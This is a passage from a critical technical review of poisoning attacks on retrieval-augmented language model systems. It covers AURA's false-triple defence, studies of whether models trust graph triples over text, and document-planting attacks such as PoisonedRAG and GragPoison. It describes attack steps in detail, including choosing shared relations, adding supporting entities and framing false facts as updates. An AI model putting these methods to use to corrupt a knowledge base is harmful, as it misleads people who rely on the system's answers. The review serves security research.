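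1. AURA looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link in the graph, known as a minimum vertex cover. Finding it exactly took nearly an hour for 150,000 nodes and failed for 180,000. For larger graphs, AURA repeatedly picks the node with the highest Σ deg(u)/deg(v), where deg is a node's number of links and v runs over the neighbours of node u. It then removes that node with its links and continues until none are left.
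2. For each chosen node, it generates false facts of two kinds. A model that predicts missing links proposes wrong but plausible ones, such as Martin Scorsese as the director of *Titanic*. A language model also invents whole nodes, such as a film called *Sinking of the Lusitania*, which receive copies of the original node's links and so appear among James Cameron's films.
3. It adds each candidate to the graph in turn and compares the system's answers with and without it. The candidate that changes the meaning of the answers most, measured as the distance between their embeddings, goes into the graph.
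4. It attaches an encrypted label to every node and link, true or false. The owner's system decrypts the labels after retrieval and discards the false facts before the model sees them.

The first step exploits how unevenly links are distributed across nodes. In a version of the WebQSP graph with 1.76 million nodes and 5.8 million triples, AURA found a set of 19,924 nodes, or 1.1%, such that every link connects to at least one of them.

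Poisoning a small set of nodes can still involve adding many false triples. Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA, a film graph that originally had 134,741, so about 65% of the resulting graph was false. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the changes as minimal. The graph has only 43,234 entities, so if each chosen node received one false fact, most of the false triples must have been links copied to invented nodes.

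Wang and colleagues found that one false fact per chosen node was nearly as harmful as two, three or four. This seems to conflict with Canedo's finding that irrelevant triples hardly matter, since a false release year shouldn't affect a question about the director. The copied links may explain the difference, because a single invented node can bring in many false triples. Wang and colleagues did not test what happens when AURA covers only part of the graph, so their results don't show how few false facts would be enough.

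Poisoning an open graph such as Wikidata at MetaQA's density of almost six false triples per entity would take about 690 million false triples, equivalent to more than two years of all Wikidata edits at the current rate. Whole-graph poisoning is therefore mainly an option for people who already control a graph or supply copies of it.

### What an accuracy of 5% means

Wang and colleagues report that AURA reduces an unauthorised user's accuracy to 5.3% with GPT-4o on MetaQA. Across four datasets and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 2 7B, accuracy ranged from 4.4% to 5.7%. The system retrieved at least one false fact for every question. With Microsoft's GraphRAG as the retrieval system, accuracy was between 7% and 8%.

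Accuracy here is the share of questions the system answered correctly with the original graph that it still answered correctly after the poisoning. GPT-4o judged whether two answers had the same meaning, so an answer that adds something false to the correct fact can count as a failure. For example, when asked for the genre of the film *Addicted*, the system originally answered drama and thriller, but after the poisoning it answered thriller, drama and comedy.

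Such additions were the most common failure. On MetaQA, 56.6% of the wrong answers contained the correct fact along with a false one, 24.7% were entirely wrong, and in 18.7% the model declined to answer. Among the questions that the system had originally answered correctly, this works out as follows:

| Result with the altered graph | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Still correct | 5.3% |
| Correct fact plus a false one | 53.6% |
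| Entirely wrong | 23.4% |
| No answer | 17.7% |

By the more lenient Hit measure, accuracy would therefore be about 59%, not 5%. The strict measure is defensible for judging whether a stolen graph is still useful, since a thief who can't tell which of three genres is false has a badly damaged graph. But the 5% doesn't mean that the system gave the wrong answer 95% of the time, and it isn't comparable with the Hit scores in other studies.

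Two features of the test also favoured AURA. The prompt told the models to use only the retrieved facts, which discouraged them from correcting false ones. The retriever also returned everything attached to an entity, so it was unlikely to miss the false facts. A system that kept only the best matches might have dropped some of them. Accuracy fell only slightly as questions required more hops, from 5.3% for one hop to 4.2% for three.

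The selection in step three mattered less than adding false facts at all. When Wang and colleagues chose among the candidates at random, the share of spoiled answers fell by 10 to 15 percentage points but was still at least four in five.

For the owner, who has the key, the system gave the same answers as before, and total response times rose by 1% to 14%.

### Finding and removing the false facts

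A thief who suspects that a graph contains false facts will try to clean it. Wang and colleagues ran four tests of this on the altered MetaQA graph:

| Method | What it looks for | False triples found or removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ODDBALL | Nodes with unusual patterns of links | 4.1% |
| Node2Vec | Links between entities that don't fit together | 3.3% |
| SEKA | Both kinds of irregularity | 5.5% |
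| TransE | Triples with a low plausibility score | 19.8% |

TransE represents entities and relations as vectors and scores a triple (h, r, t) as −‖h + r − t‖, so a triple is plausible if the head vector plus the relation vector is close to the tail vector. Wang and colleagues trained it on the original, clean graph, which a thief wouldn't have. After the clean-up with TransE, accuracy rose from 5.3% to 17.7%.

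These low detection rates are less impressive than they look. The first three methods search for anomalies, which assumes that most of the graph is normal, but here false triples outnumbered true ones. TransE is also one of the models Wang and colleagues used to propose false links, so it is likely to rate such links as plausible. They don't report how many true triples each method flagged or deleted, so the tests don't show how many the thief would lose in a clean-up.

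Two simpler checks are missing. Invented nodes have the same links as the nodes they imitate, so searching for nodes with identical neighbours might expose many of them. A film with several release years also stands out, because it should have only one. Neither check would reveal which version is true, but a language model could often tell for well-known films. AURA is meant to protect graphs of facts that few outsiders know, so a thief would have much less information for identifying the true version.

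## Whether models trust graph facts more than text

In most attacks so far, the model got its evidence from the graph alone. Some systems, such as Think-on-Graph 2.0, also retrieve text, so a false triple can reach the prompt together with a passage that gives the correct answer. The passage protects the user only if the model follows it instead of the triple.

To find out whether a model favours one format, a test has to present the same false claim twice, once as a triple against a correct passage and once as a passage against a correct triple. The preference for triples is then

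P(false answer | false triple, correct text) − P(false answer | false text, correct triple).

If the result is zero, the format makes no difference. Both terms are high for a model that is easy to fool and low for one that already knows the answer, so neither model would appear to prefer one format.

### How ConflictQA pits triples against text

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, came close to this design with a benchmark called ConflictQA, published in April 2026. They took questions from WebQSP and CWQ and prepared the evidence in four steps:

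1. A search of the graph finds paths from the topic entity to the correct answers. Three people check each path, and it stays only if all three agree that it answers the question. For a question about the birthplace of the director of the film *Roma*, a path through the filming location also ends at Mexico City, but it doesn't count.
2. The correct text is the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article on each answer. If the paragraph lacks the fact in question, GPT-4o adds it.
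3. GPT-4o suggests as many plausible wrong answers as there are right ones. These replace the right answers in the triples.
4. GPT-4o writes Wikipedia-style text from the false triples, so both formats make the same false claims.

For 802 one-hop questions, either source alone is enough to answer. The model sees about two triples and a few hundred words of text, and one source is false. Another 430 questions take several hops and require both sources. For example, to name the city where the winner of the 2018 Golden Lion was filmed, the model has to learn from the graph which film won.

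Zhao, Zhu and colleagues gave the evidence directly to the models, without a retriever, so their results concern only adoption. They warned the models in the prompt that the triples and texts might conflict. They ran every question with the sources in both orders and averaged the scores. They tested 12 models, including nine general ones, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, and three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before they answer.

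### When either source is enough

With correct evidence from both sources, GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 90.17 on the one-hop questions. Its score fell to 68.45 when the text was false and to 46.74 when the triples were false. The other 11 models also lost more to false triples than to false text. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost.

| Model | Either source enough: false triples | Either source enough: false text | Both needed: false triples | Both needed: false text |
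| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 9.8 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 35.5 |
| Open-Mistral-7B | 51.8 | 14.4 | 29.9 | 22.2 |
| Mistral Large | 31.3 | 23.4 | 9.5 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 25.6 | 21.0 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.4 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
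| Qwen3-30B (reasoning) | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 29.6 | 21.5 | 8.7 | 33.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 39.1 | 23.4 | 12.8 | 23.7 |

F1 does not directly show which source a model followed. Each question has as many wrong answers as right ones, so a model that lists everything from both sources has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3, but never an exact match. GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answers to 32% of questions with false triples and 52% of those with false text. If the rest of its F1 came from such mixed lists, then with false triples it gave mixed lists on 22% of questions and entirely wrong answers on about 46%, compared with 25% and 23% with false text. On this rough estimate, GPT-5.1 mixed right and wrong answers about equally often in both cases, but was twice as likely to be entirely wrong when the triples were false.

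The one-hop results are good evidence that a correct passage only partly protects a model against a false triple. But they may overstate the danger from an attacker who can only add triples. ConflictQA replaces the correct triples, while this attacker would leave them in place, so the right answer would appear in both the passage and the triples given to the model.

### When the answer needs both sources

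Zhao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that false triples consistently do more harm than false text in both settings, except for reasoning models on the questions that need both sources. Their results for those 430 questions don't support this conclusion. Eight of the 12 models lost more F1 to false text, including five of the nine general models. GPT-4o lost 14.66 points to false triples and 26.52 to false text. Qwen3-8B, Open-Mistral-7B and GPT-5.1 lost more to false triples, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the same amount to each. By exact match, ten models lost more to false text.

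These losses are hard to compare because the models start from different scores in each test, and a model that starts at 54 can lose fewer points than one that starts at 84. Before anyone added false evidence, the models scored between 43 and 67 in the test with false triples, where the correct answer is in the text. They scored between 74 and 90 in the test with false text, where the correct answer is in the triples.

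Relative losses are a fairer comparison, but they are also mixed. Seven models lost a larger share of their F1 to false text, and five lost a larger share to false triples. All 12 models scored lower after the conflict with false triples than with false text, which favours the original claim, but they had also started at least 21 points lower. None of the three comparisons is conclusive, so the claim that false triples always hurt more holds only for the one-hop questions.

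In the tests without any conflict, where all the evidence was true, models did much better when the triples contained the answer than when the text did. Perhaps an answer is easier to pick out of two or three triples than out of several hundred words. This could also partly explain the one-hop result, if models were missing the answer in the text rather than trusting the triples more.

### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

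The preference also depends on how the prompt asks for the answer. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to reason step by step before it answers. With false triples, this raised exact match for all 12 models except o3-mini, which reasons without being told to and did slightly worse. With false text, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B made more mistakes, while GPT-5.1 and the reasoning models improved.

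Step-by-step reasoning helped the two small models against false triples but hurt them against false text, as would be expected if it only shifted their trust from triples to text. GPT-5.1 improved in both cases, so it apparently also got better at identifying the correct source.

DeepSeek-V3.2 allows a closer comparison because the test includes it with and without its reasoning mode. The table shows its F1 with conflicting evidence.

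| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False triples, either source enough | 43.6 | 54.6 |
| False text, either source enough | 66.6 | 62.7 |
| False triples, both needed | 36.8 | 55.4 |
| False text, both needed | 61.1 | 56.3 |

Reasoning made DeepSeek much more resistant to false triples and slightly less resistant to false text. With reasoning, its scores also depended far less on whether the triples or the text were false.

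One example shows how reasoning can go wrong. The question is which city the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died in. One text attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon, and a triple correctly states that he died in New York City. A second text, a 213-word description of Los Angeles, mentions that Nixon died there.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it named both cities. When it reasoned first, it noticed the contradiction, judged the text more reliable because of its "detailed context", and answered only "Los Angeles". Its F1 on this question therefore fell from 0.67 to zero. The detail in the passage was about Los Angeles and did not support the claim about Nixon's death. GPT-4o made this error even though it almost certainly encountered the correct fact in training. A two-stage prompt that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues propose as a remedy produced the right answer.

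Zhao, Zhu and colleagues report that models often justified their choice of false text in this way. A model's stated reasons don't always determine its answer, but the scores for the small models and for DeepSeek fit that explanation. An attacker who plants a bare triple therefore probably has a better chance against a system that answers immediately than against one that reasons first.

### Is it the format or something else?

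ConflictQA's triples differ from its passages in more than notation. They are much shorter, state the required fact outright, and contain almost nothing else.

Brevity alone is unlikely to make models trust a claim more. *"Merge Conflicts!"* (Qian, Zhao and Wu, 2023), an early test, compared false claims in a single sentence, such as that Theodore Roosevelt was born in Boston, with the same claims in a paragraph of three or four sentences. GPT-3.5 kept its original answers 57.2% of the time after the single sentence and 54.4% after the paragraph. MPT-7B, a small open model, did so 44.5% and 42.1% of the time. The longer version therefore misled both models slightly more, though the claims contradicted what the models had learned in training rather than a second source.

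Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of format more closely in *Format as a Prior*. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o-mini and several from the Qwen3 family, pairs of contradictory claims with supporting evidence. GPT-4o-mini converted some of the evidence into triples, tables or infoboxes (the fact boxes on Wikipedia pages). To keep the models' memory from affecting the results, Liu and colleagues used only claims that a model had failed to produce in 16 attempts without evidence. They also randomised the order.

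When the conversion could extract any number of triples, five of the ten models (all four Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma 2 model) chose the claim in the triples more often than the one in the text, and the other five chose the text more often. When Liu and colleagues matched the facts in the triples and the text, all ten models chose the text more often. Among answers that took one side, an average of 34% matched the triples.

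The models also favored the triples more often when there were more of them, in about 33% of one-sided answers with four triples against a passage and about 47% with 12. When Liu and colleagues replaced many of the brackets and separators with random characters, the triples' share fell by about five percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and not at all for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the models respond more to the triples' content than to their formatting.

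These results are difficult to reconcile with ConflictQA, where two triples were enough to outweigh a long passage. A likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of text. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a news article about a politician cites election results, quotes colleagues and concludes that the evidence "overwhelmingly supports" the claim. ConflictQA's correct passages are introductions to encyclopedia articles, with the important fact somewhere inside. If models follow whichever source makes the claim more forcefully, they should favor triples over the encyclopedia passages but favor the news article over triples. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

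Some support comes from *When Specifications Conflict* (2026), which describes tests where models received two incompatible specifications for the same task. In mathematics, the models favoured formal specifications, including those that had been put into natural language, which suggests that precise content matters as well as notation. Their order of preference changed in software and clinical tasks, so the result may not carry over to facts.

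Evidence order has too little effect to explain the difference between false triples and false text in ConflictQA. Reversing the sources changed GPT-5.1's F1 by 4.8 points when the triples were false and by 0.5 when the text was false, while F1 differed by 21.7 points between the two cases. Averaging over both orders also removes most of the order effect. Order can still matter a lot for individual models, such as Qwen3-8B, which scored 19.7 points higher when the correct text came before the false triples.

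Who wrote the text could matter too. GPT-4o wrote all the false passages in ConflictQA, while the correct ones came mostly from Wikipedia. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, cite earlier findings that models prefer text written by a language model. This preference would make the false passages more convincing, so it can't explain why false triples did more damage on the one-hop questions. It might help explain why false text did so much damage on the other questions.

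### Preferences differ between model families

A test with numbers instead of triples found a split between models similar to the one Liu and colleagues found. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models a series of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts. The Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. In Liu and colleagues' results, Qwen3 chose triples, Llama and Mistral chose text, and the two Gemma models differed from each other.

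The pattern isn't reliable enough to predict how a particular system will behave. In ConflictQA, Open-Mistral-7B was one of the models most easily misled by triples. The effect of order also varies between tasks. Carletti and colleagues found that models generally gave more weight to whatever came last, but Qwen3-8B did the opposite with false triples in ConflictQA.

File format can change which evidence a system uses even when none of the evidence conflicts. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) compares document systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba that received the same material in several formats. CSV, a plain table format, accounted for 52% of the changes in the evidence they relied on, and JSON, a format for structured data, accounted for 24%. A graph system might therefore change its answers when it switches to another way of writing triples, even if the graph stays the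 same.

Users are also less likely to learn that two sources conflict when the sources are in different formats. Based on Liu and colleagues' counts, models mentioned both claims in about 30% of answers when both were plain text, but in about 11% when one was a set of triples.

### Named sources and repeated claims

Schuster and colleagues kept the format fixed and changed the name of the source. They showed 13 open models two tables with contradictory facts about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models could not know the facts, so any consistent change in their answers had to come from the attribution.

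All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled as having none. Governments ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual. The ranking stayed largely the same when the models could reply that the question had no answer.

Many KG-RAG prompts list triples without their sources. If the preference carries over to triples, models would tend to favor a passage from a named newspaper over a false triple with no source, and an attacker would benefit from a graph that attaches respectable sources to its facts. However, Schuster and colleagues did not test triples, and their models chose between two options without reasoning first.

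In one test, Carletti and colleagues labeled a forecast that contradicted the correct data as coming from an external tool. Several Qwen3 and Gemma models followed the forecast almost every time when it came last. Explicit signs that a source was unreliable had only a limited effect by comparison. The way a system introduces its graph results may therefore affect whether a model accepts them as much as the notation does, but this experiment used numerical forecasts rather than facts from a graph.

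Repetition could lead models to choose a less reliable source over a better one. When Schuster and colleagues showed a social media user's table twice and a government's table once, all 13 models chose the social media version. The second copy, from the same user, shifted the probability of the answers by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two social media users above a single copy shifted it by only six, so the models responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of people making the claim.

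This is a concern for graphs, where several paths can restate one fact, but the effect is less uniform there. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented claims and asked how likely each was to be true. The supporting evidence came as one path, five paths from the same study, or five paths from different studies. The table shows the change in the stated probability, in percentage points.

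| Model | From one path to five, same study | From one study to five, still five paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +7.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | −4.5 | +8.0 |

Qwen3-4B treated repeated paths almost as if they were independent evidence. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini became slightly less confident when the paths repeated one study and more confident when they came from different studies. Adding paths to the same target answer in a poisoned graph could therefore persuade some models and make others less confident in it, at least if the prompt shows where each path comes from.

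### What a cleaner test would look like

A better experiment would separate the effect of the notation from that of everything that usually comes with it. It would write each claim, true and false, in three forms: a triple, a single sentence with the same content, and a paragraph. It would pair every form of the false claim with every form of the true one. The same model would write both versions in a pair, and each version would have the same number of facts and appear first equally often.

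The test would also need models' scores when given each source alone. Carletti and colleagues found that these scores were very high, so most of their models' errors when the sources conflicted must have come from choosing the wrong source, not from misreading the right one. ConflictQA has no such scores for the one-hop questions, so it is unclear whether models rejected the correct text or failed to find the answer in it.

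Tests should also record what each model already knows. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) do this with the GRACE benchmark by first asking each question without evidence. One version of their graph contains both the true and the false answer, which is closer to an attack that only adds triples. GRACE has no text passages that compete with the graph, but the same method would work with them and would show whether a preference for triples persists on facts the model doesn't know.

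The single-sentence version would be the most informative for security. If it misled models as often as the triple did, the danger would come from short, explicit claims from any source, and rewriting retrieved triples as sentences would not make a system safer.

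## Planting false documents compared with inserting false triples

Zhao and colleagues' attacker writes false triples directly into the graph. Many systems don't give outsiders that access, but they do take in outside documents, such as web pages or files in a shared folder. If a system searches its documents directly, passages from a false document compete with passages from true ones for retrieval. If the system first builds a graph from the documents, the false claim must also be extracted into the graph. An attacker who plants documents therefore needs less access than one who inserts triples, but has less control over what the answering model receives.

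### Passages written for one question

Zou, Geng and colleagues published PoisonedRAG, the standard attack on ordinary retrieval systems, in 2025. Like a poisoned triple, a planted passage works only if the system retrieves it and the model adopts it.

The version for attackers who can't see inside the system builds each passage as

P = S + I,

where S is the target question, copied word for word, and I is a short text by a language model that states the wrong answer. S makes the passage similar enough to the question for the system to retrieve it, and I supplies the false claim. The usual budget is five passages per question. Chang, Li and colleagues, in *One Shot Dominance*, describe an attack that needs only one poisoned document, and criticise earlier methods for needing several or for working only on simple questions.

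A PoisonedRAG passage contains its target question, so it is of little use against other questions. A false triple in a shared graph, however, could affect every question whose path through the graph includes it.

### Why building a graph weakens the attack

The PoisonedRAG attack succeeds less often when the system first turns its documents into a graph. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on NaiveRAG, which retrieves chunks of text by similarity, and on GraphRAG and LightRAG, which build graphs from text and both used GPT-4o-mini. They used four sets of about 300 questions each and planted five texts of up to 30 tokens for each question. The table shows the attack success rates.

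| Questions | NaiveRAG | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue (general knowledge) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

One of their examples is the question of how to mitigate Stuxnet, a piece of malware. The correct answer takes two hops: Stuxnet uses a technique called DLL injection, and a certain kind of endpoint protection blocks DLL injection. PoisonedRAG's text skips the technique and simply names the wrong countermeasures for Stuxnet. Liang and colleagues give three reasons why this works less well against a graph:

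1. The model that builds the graph may leave out the important part of the planted text when it extracts entities and relations.
2. If true and false statements appear in the same stretch of text, the model tends to write an accurate description, because the true statements fit better with everything else it is reading.
3. GraphRAG ranks relations partly by how many links their entities have. DLL injection has many links in a graph about malware, whereas an entity that only the planted text mentions has very few, so the false relation may not reach the prompt.

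These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them separately, and the drop itself is hard to interpret. The published rates count any incorrect answer as a success for the attacker, without separating out mistakes the system would have made anyway. This probably matters, because Liang and colleagues generated their questions from two-hop paths in GraphRAG's own graph, so GraphRAG should have been able to answer more of them than NaiveRAG before any attack. Some of the fall from 88.4% to 57.6% may therefore reflect ordinary errors that the graph prevented.

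The systems may also have retrieved different amounts of evidence. The default settings list a value of 3 for NaiveRAG and 60 for LightRAG, apparently the number of items each retrieves. Five planted texts could fill most of a three-chunk prompt much more easily than a 60-item one. Testing NaiveRAG with a larger limit would have shown how much of its weakness came from this difference.

### Replacing a relation that many questions share

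Liang and colleagues then designed GragPoison, an attack on graphs built from text. Different questions often depend on the same link, which the attack exploits. For example, the answers to "how to mitigate Stuxnet" and "how to detect Stuxnet" both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses, so one false statement about the technique can spoil both.

The attacker can add documents but can't see the existing ones or the graph. The attack has three stages:

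1. A language model breaks each target question into steps and guesses the relations it depends on. The attack picks the relation that the most questions share, sets those questions aside, and repeats this until every question is covered. This is a standard approximation for the set cover problem, in which one looks for the fewest sets that together contain every item.
2. For each chosen relation r = (u, v), the attack writes text that supports a rival r\* = (u, v\*), where v\* is an entity of the same type as v. In the example, u is Stuxnet, v is DLL injection and v\* is process hollowing, another real technique. The text also tells a cover story, in which the malware has switched from one technique to the other, so that the two statements don't seem to contradict each other.
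3. More text connects v\* to five supporting entities and connects those entities to u. This gives v\* more links and places it in a dense cluster, which raises its rank in GraphRAG's retrieval.

The second stage resembles Zhao and colleagues' attack, which also keeps the head and the relation and replaces the tail. Their attack has no equivalent of the third stage, because RoG returns every path that matches its plan, regardless of how many links an entity has.

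The next table shows the results on GraphRAG when the attacker uses GPT-4o to write the planted text. The last two columns give the amount of that text in tokens per target question.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG success | GragPoison success | Questions per poisoned relation | PoisonedRAG text | GragPoison text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 | 148 | 122 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 | 154 | 105 |
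| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 | 165 | 133 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 | 138 | 117 |

Increasing the number of supporting entities from zero to three raised the success rate by 40% to 60%, while increasing it from five to ten added only about one percentage point. This is the best evidence for the claim that GraphRAG's preference for well-connected entities protects it from isolated falsehoods. It also shows that an attacker who knows about the preference can exploit it.

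The GragPoison paper's introduction says that GragPoison needs 68% less text than PoisonedRAG, but in the best case in the table (geography) it needs 68% as much, a saving of 32%. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B writes the text, the saving on geography reaches 58%, but the success rate drops to 58.7%. If the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, GragPoison needs more text than PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue and geography, because the supporting text then has to lead to a separate answer for each question.

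The comparison for specific wrong answers also lists the same success rates for PoisonedRAG, on all four sets of questions, as the test in which any wrong answer counted. That would be correct only if every wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted, which is very unlikely across some 1,200 questions. Perhaps someone copied the figures from one table to the other. GragPoison's rates in this test, between 73.8% and 95.0%, are hard to assess without knowing how strictly the answers were judged.

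The graphs in these tests were also small, with 823 relations for MuSiQue and 599 for geography. At 3.4 questions per poisoned relation, an attack on 300 questions targets about 88 relations, and for each one it adds a false link plus ten links for the supporting entities. If the extractor picks up all of them, the attack adds roughly 970 relations, more than the clean graph contained. Liang and colleagues found that the success rate on MuSiQue fell only from 92.5% to 89.2% when they built the graph from the full corpus rather than a quarter of it. The full corpus is still tiny, so this result is weak evidence about a graph with millions of relations.

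GragPoison left the key parts of the answers unchanged in a random sample of questions outside the target set. This is surprising for a graph with so many false links, and it suggests that the damage is confined to the relations under attack.

### A direct comparison on building regulations

The best evidence on whether targeting the graph makes an attack more effective comes from a master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, November 2026). It tested both kinds of attack on the same documents, with the same number of passages and the same scoring rule. The documents were the UK government's guidance on building regulations, split into 850 chunks, from which LightRAG had built a graph with 22,751 relations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 150 questions about requirements such as the minimum width of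 an escape stair.

The text attack followed PoisonedRAG. Each passage contained the question and a paragraph that looked like an official provision but gave a wrong value. The graph attack followed GragPoison. It targeted an entity that appears in several parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and added a false claim about where a rule on that entity applies. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal.

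The thesis reports the results separately for two halves of the questions. The table gives the average of the two.

| Attack | Passages per question | Attacker's value replaced the correct one | Correct value missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 1 | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| Text | 3 | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| Text | 5 | 24.2% | 61.1% |
| Graph | 5 | 17.5% | 51.3% |

Before running any attack, He registered a prediction that the graph attack would succeed more often, but the text attack did. With three runs per question, the text attack succeeded in most runs on 33 of the 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Only the text attack met that threshold on 20 questions, and only the graph attack did on nine. This is good evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence that the text attack is better, since a difference of that size would arise by chance about 3% of the time and the study ran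 several tests.

The result also counts less against GragPoison than it seems to, because the thesis tested a weaker version of the graph attack. This version left out the claim that the false fact is more recent, which was the most effective part of the cover story in the tests by Liang and colleagues. It also made claims about where a rule applies, while the scoring looked for a wrong value, which the text attack stated directly. This mismatch may explain some of the gap between the two attacks, because the gap is proportionally smaller when one counts only missing correct values.

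Giving both attacks five passages per question also removes GragPoison's main advantage, that one passage can serve several questions. The thesis therefore compares how well the passages work, not how many are needed to attack a large set of questions. In a later analysis, He separately examined 60 questions whose attacked entity also featured in another target question. The gap between the attacks was smaller there, with nine successes for the graph attack and 11 for the other, but these counts are too small to attribute the narrower gap to the shared entities.

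The labels "text" and "graph" are somewhat misleading, because both attacks planted ordinary documents and LightRAG extracted relations from all of them. The text attack added 7,186 relations that came only from planted documents, and the graph attack added 6,416. The text attack used at most 750 passages, so each contributed about ten relations or more on average. Someone who plants a single paragraph may therefore add more false links to a graph than someone who inserts one well-chosen triple, but has little control over which links they are.

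### More passages change the balance of evidence

In the thesis, the system cited the attacker's passage in every answer, even when there was only one per question. But the attacker's value replaced the correct one in only 13.3% of answers. Getting the system to adopt the false value was therefore harder than retrieval, as it was for SubgraphRAG in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

Increasing the number of planted passages from one to five raised their share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42% and almost doubled the attack's success rate. The system also cited more true sources, so the model usually had the correct value in its input when it gave the wrong one.

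For RoG, by contrast, the damage from false triples had nearly levelled off after the first ten. A second passage may have more effect than a second path because it looks like another document confirming the first, which would fit Schuster and colleagues' finding on repetition. But GragPoison gained little from more than three versions of the same false statement, so the benefit of repetition is limited.

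The same attack could also succeed in one run and fail in the next. With five passages, the model answered with the attacker's value in all three runs on 19 questions, in one or two runs on 38 and in none on 93. Users who ask an important question twice might therefore notice that something is wrong, though asking twice would have exposed only a minority of the false answers that appeared in most or all runs.

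The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 1 to 5. Of the 134 answers to attacked questions that it gave the highest rating, only 11.9% were fully correct. False values that relaxed a safety requirement succeeded as often as those that tightened it, at 18.1% each across the 127 questions where both were planted.

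### Did the graph help or hurt?

Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG does less damage to systems with a graph, but one result in the thesis suggests the opposite. The same planted passages were tested on LightRAG with the graph switched off, so that it searched only the text. On 75 targeted questions, the attack lowered the share of fully correct answers from 91.5% to 70.7%, counting only the questions the system answered. With the graph switched on, the correct value was missing from 60% of the answers to the same questions, so at most 40% can have been fully correct.

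He doesn't conclude from this that the graph made the attack worse, because the run without the graph asked each question only once and differed in other ways from the main experiment. Those are good reasons for caution, but it would be surprising if repetition explained all of a gap of at least 30 points.

A possible explanation is that the false claim can also enter the prompt through the graph. LightRAG adds text chunks to the prompt, along with descriptions of entities and relations that it has compiled from all its documents. In one test in the thesis, a filter kept every planted passage out of the prompt, but the attacker's value still replaced the correct one in five of 216 answers. When He examined the full prompt for two questions with such failures, the false claim was in the descriptions every time.

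Five of 216 is a small number, so the descriptions alone don't seem to persuade the model often. They might do more harm when combined with a passage that makes the same claim, but nobody has tested this. The two studies also used different documents, models and versions of LightRAG. Whether a text-built graph protects against planted passages probably depends on the system, and the 88.4% and 57.6% from MuSiQue are weak evidence that it does.

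### Presenting the false fact as an update

The most effective way to make a false relation believable in these attacks is to claim that it is newer than the true one. When Liang and colleagues removed that claim, GragPoison's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points on average, and by 32.9 on the cyber-security questions. Removing the explanation for the change lowered the rate by 11.6 points, and removing the explicit denial of the old fact lowered it by 7.0.

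The attack dates its false claims after the model's training, so the model can't check them against its parametric knowledge. In one published example, planted text reports that Los Angeles has overtaken New York as the most populous US city. GPT-4o-mini had certainly learned the correct answer in training, but it wrote an essay about Los Angeles. The most important difference between a document and a triple may be that a document can explain why the answer has changed, while a plain triple has no room for an explanation.

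*KEPo* (short for "knowledge evolution poison", 2026) builds the whole attack on this idea. It presents the false fact as the latest in a series of changes that begins with the true one. The true fact then supports the false one instead of contradicting it, which matters because a graph builder tends to favour whatever fits the rest of the text. A maintainer who checked the planted document against the existing graph would also find that much of the document is right.

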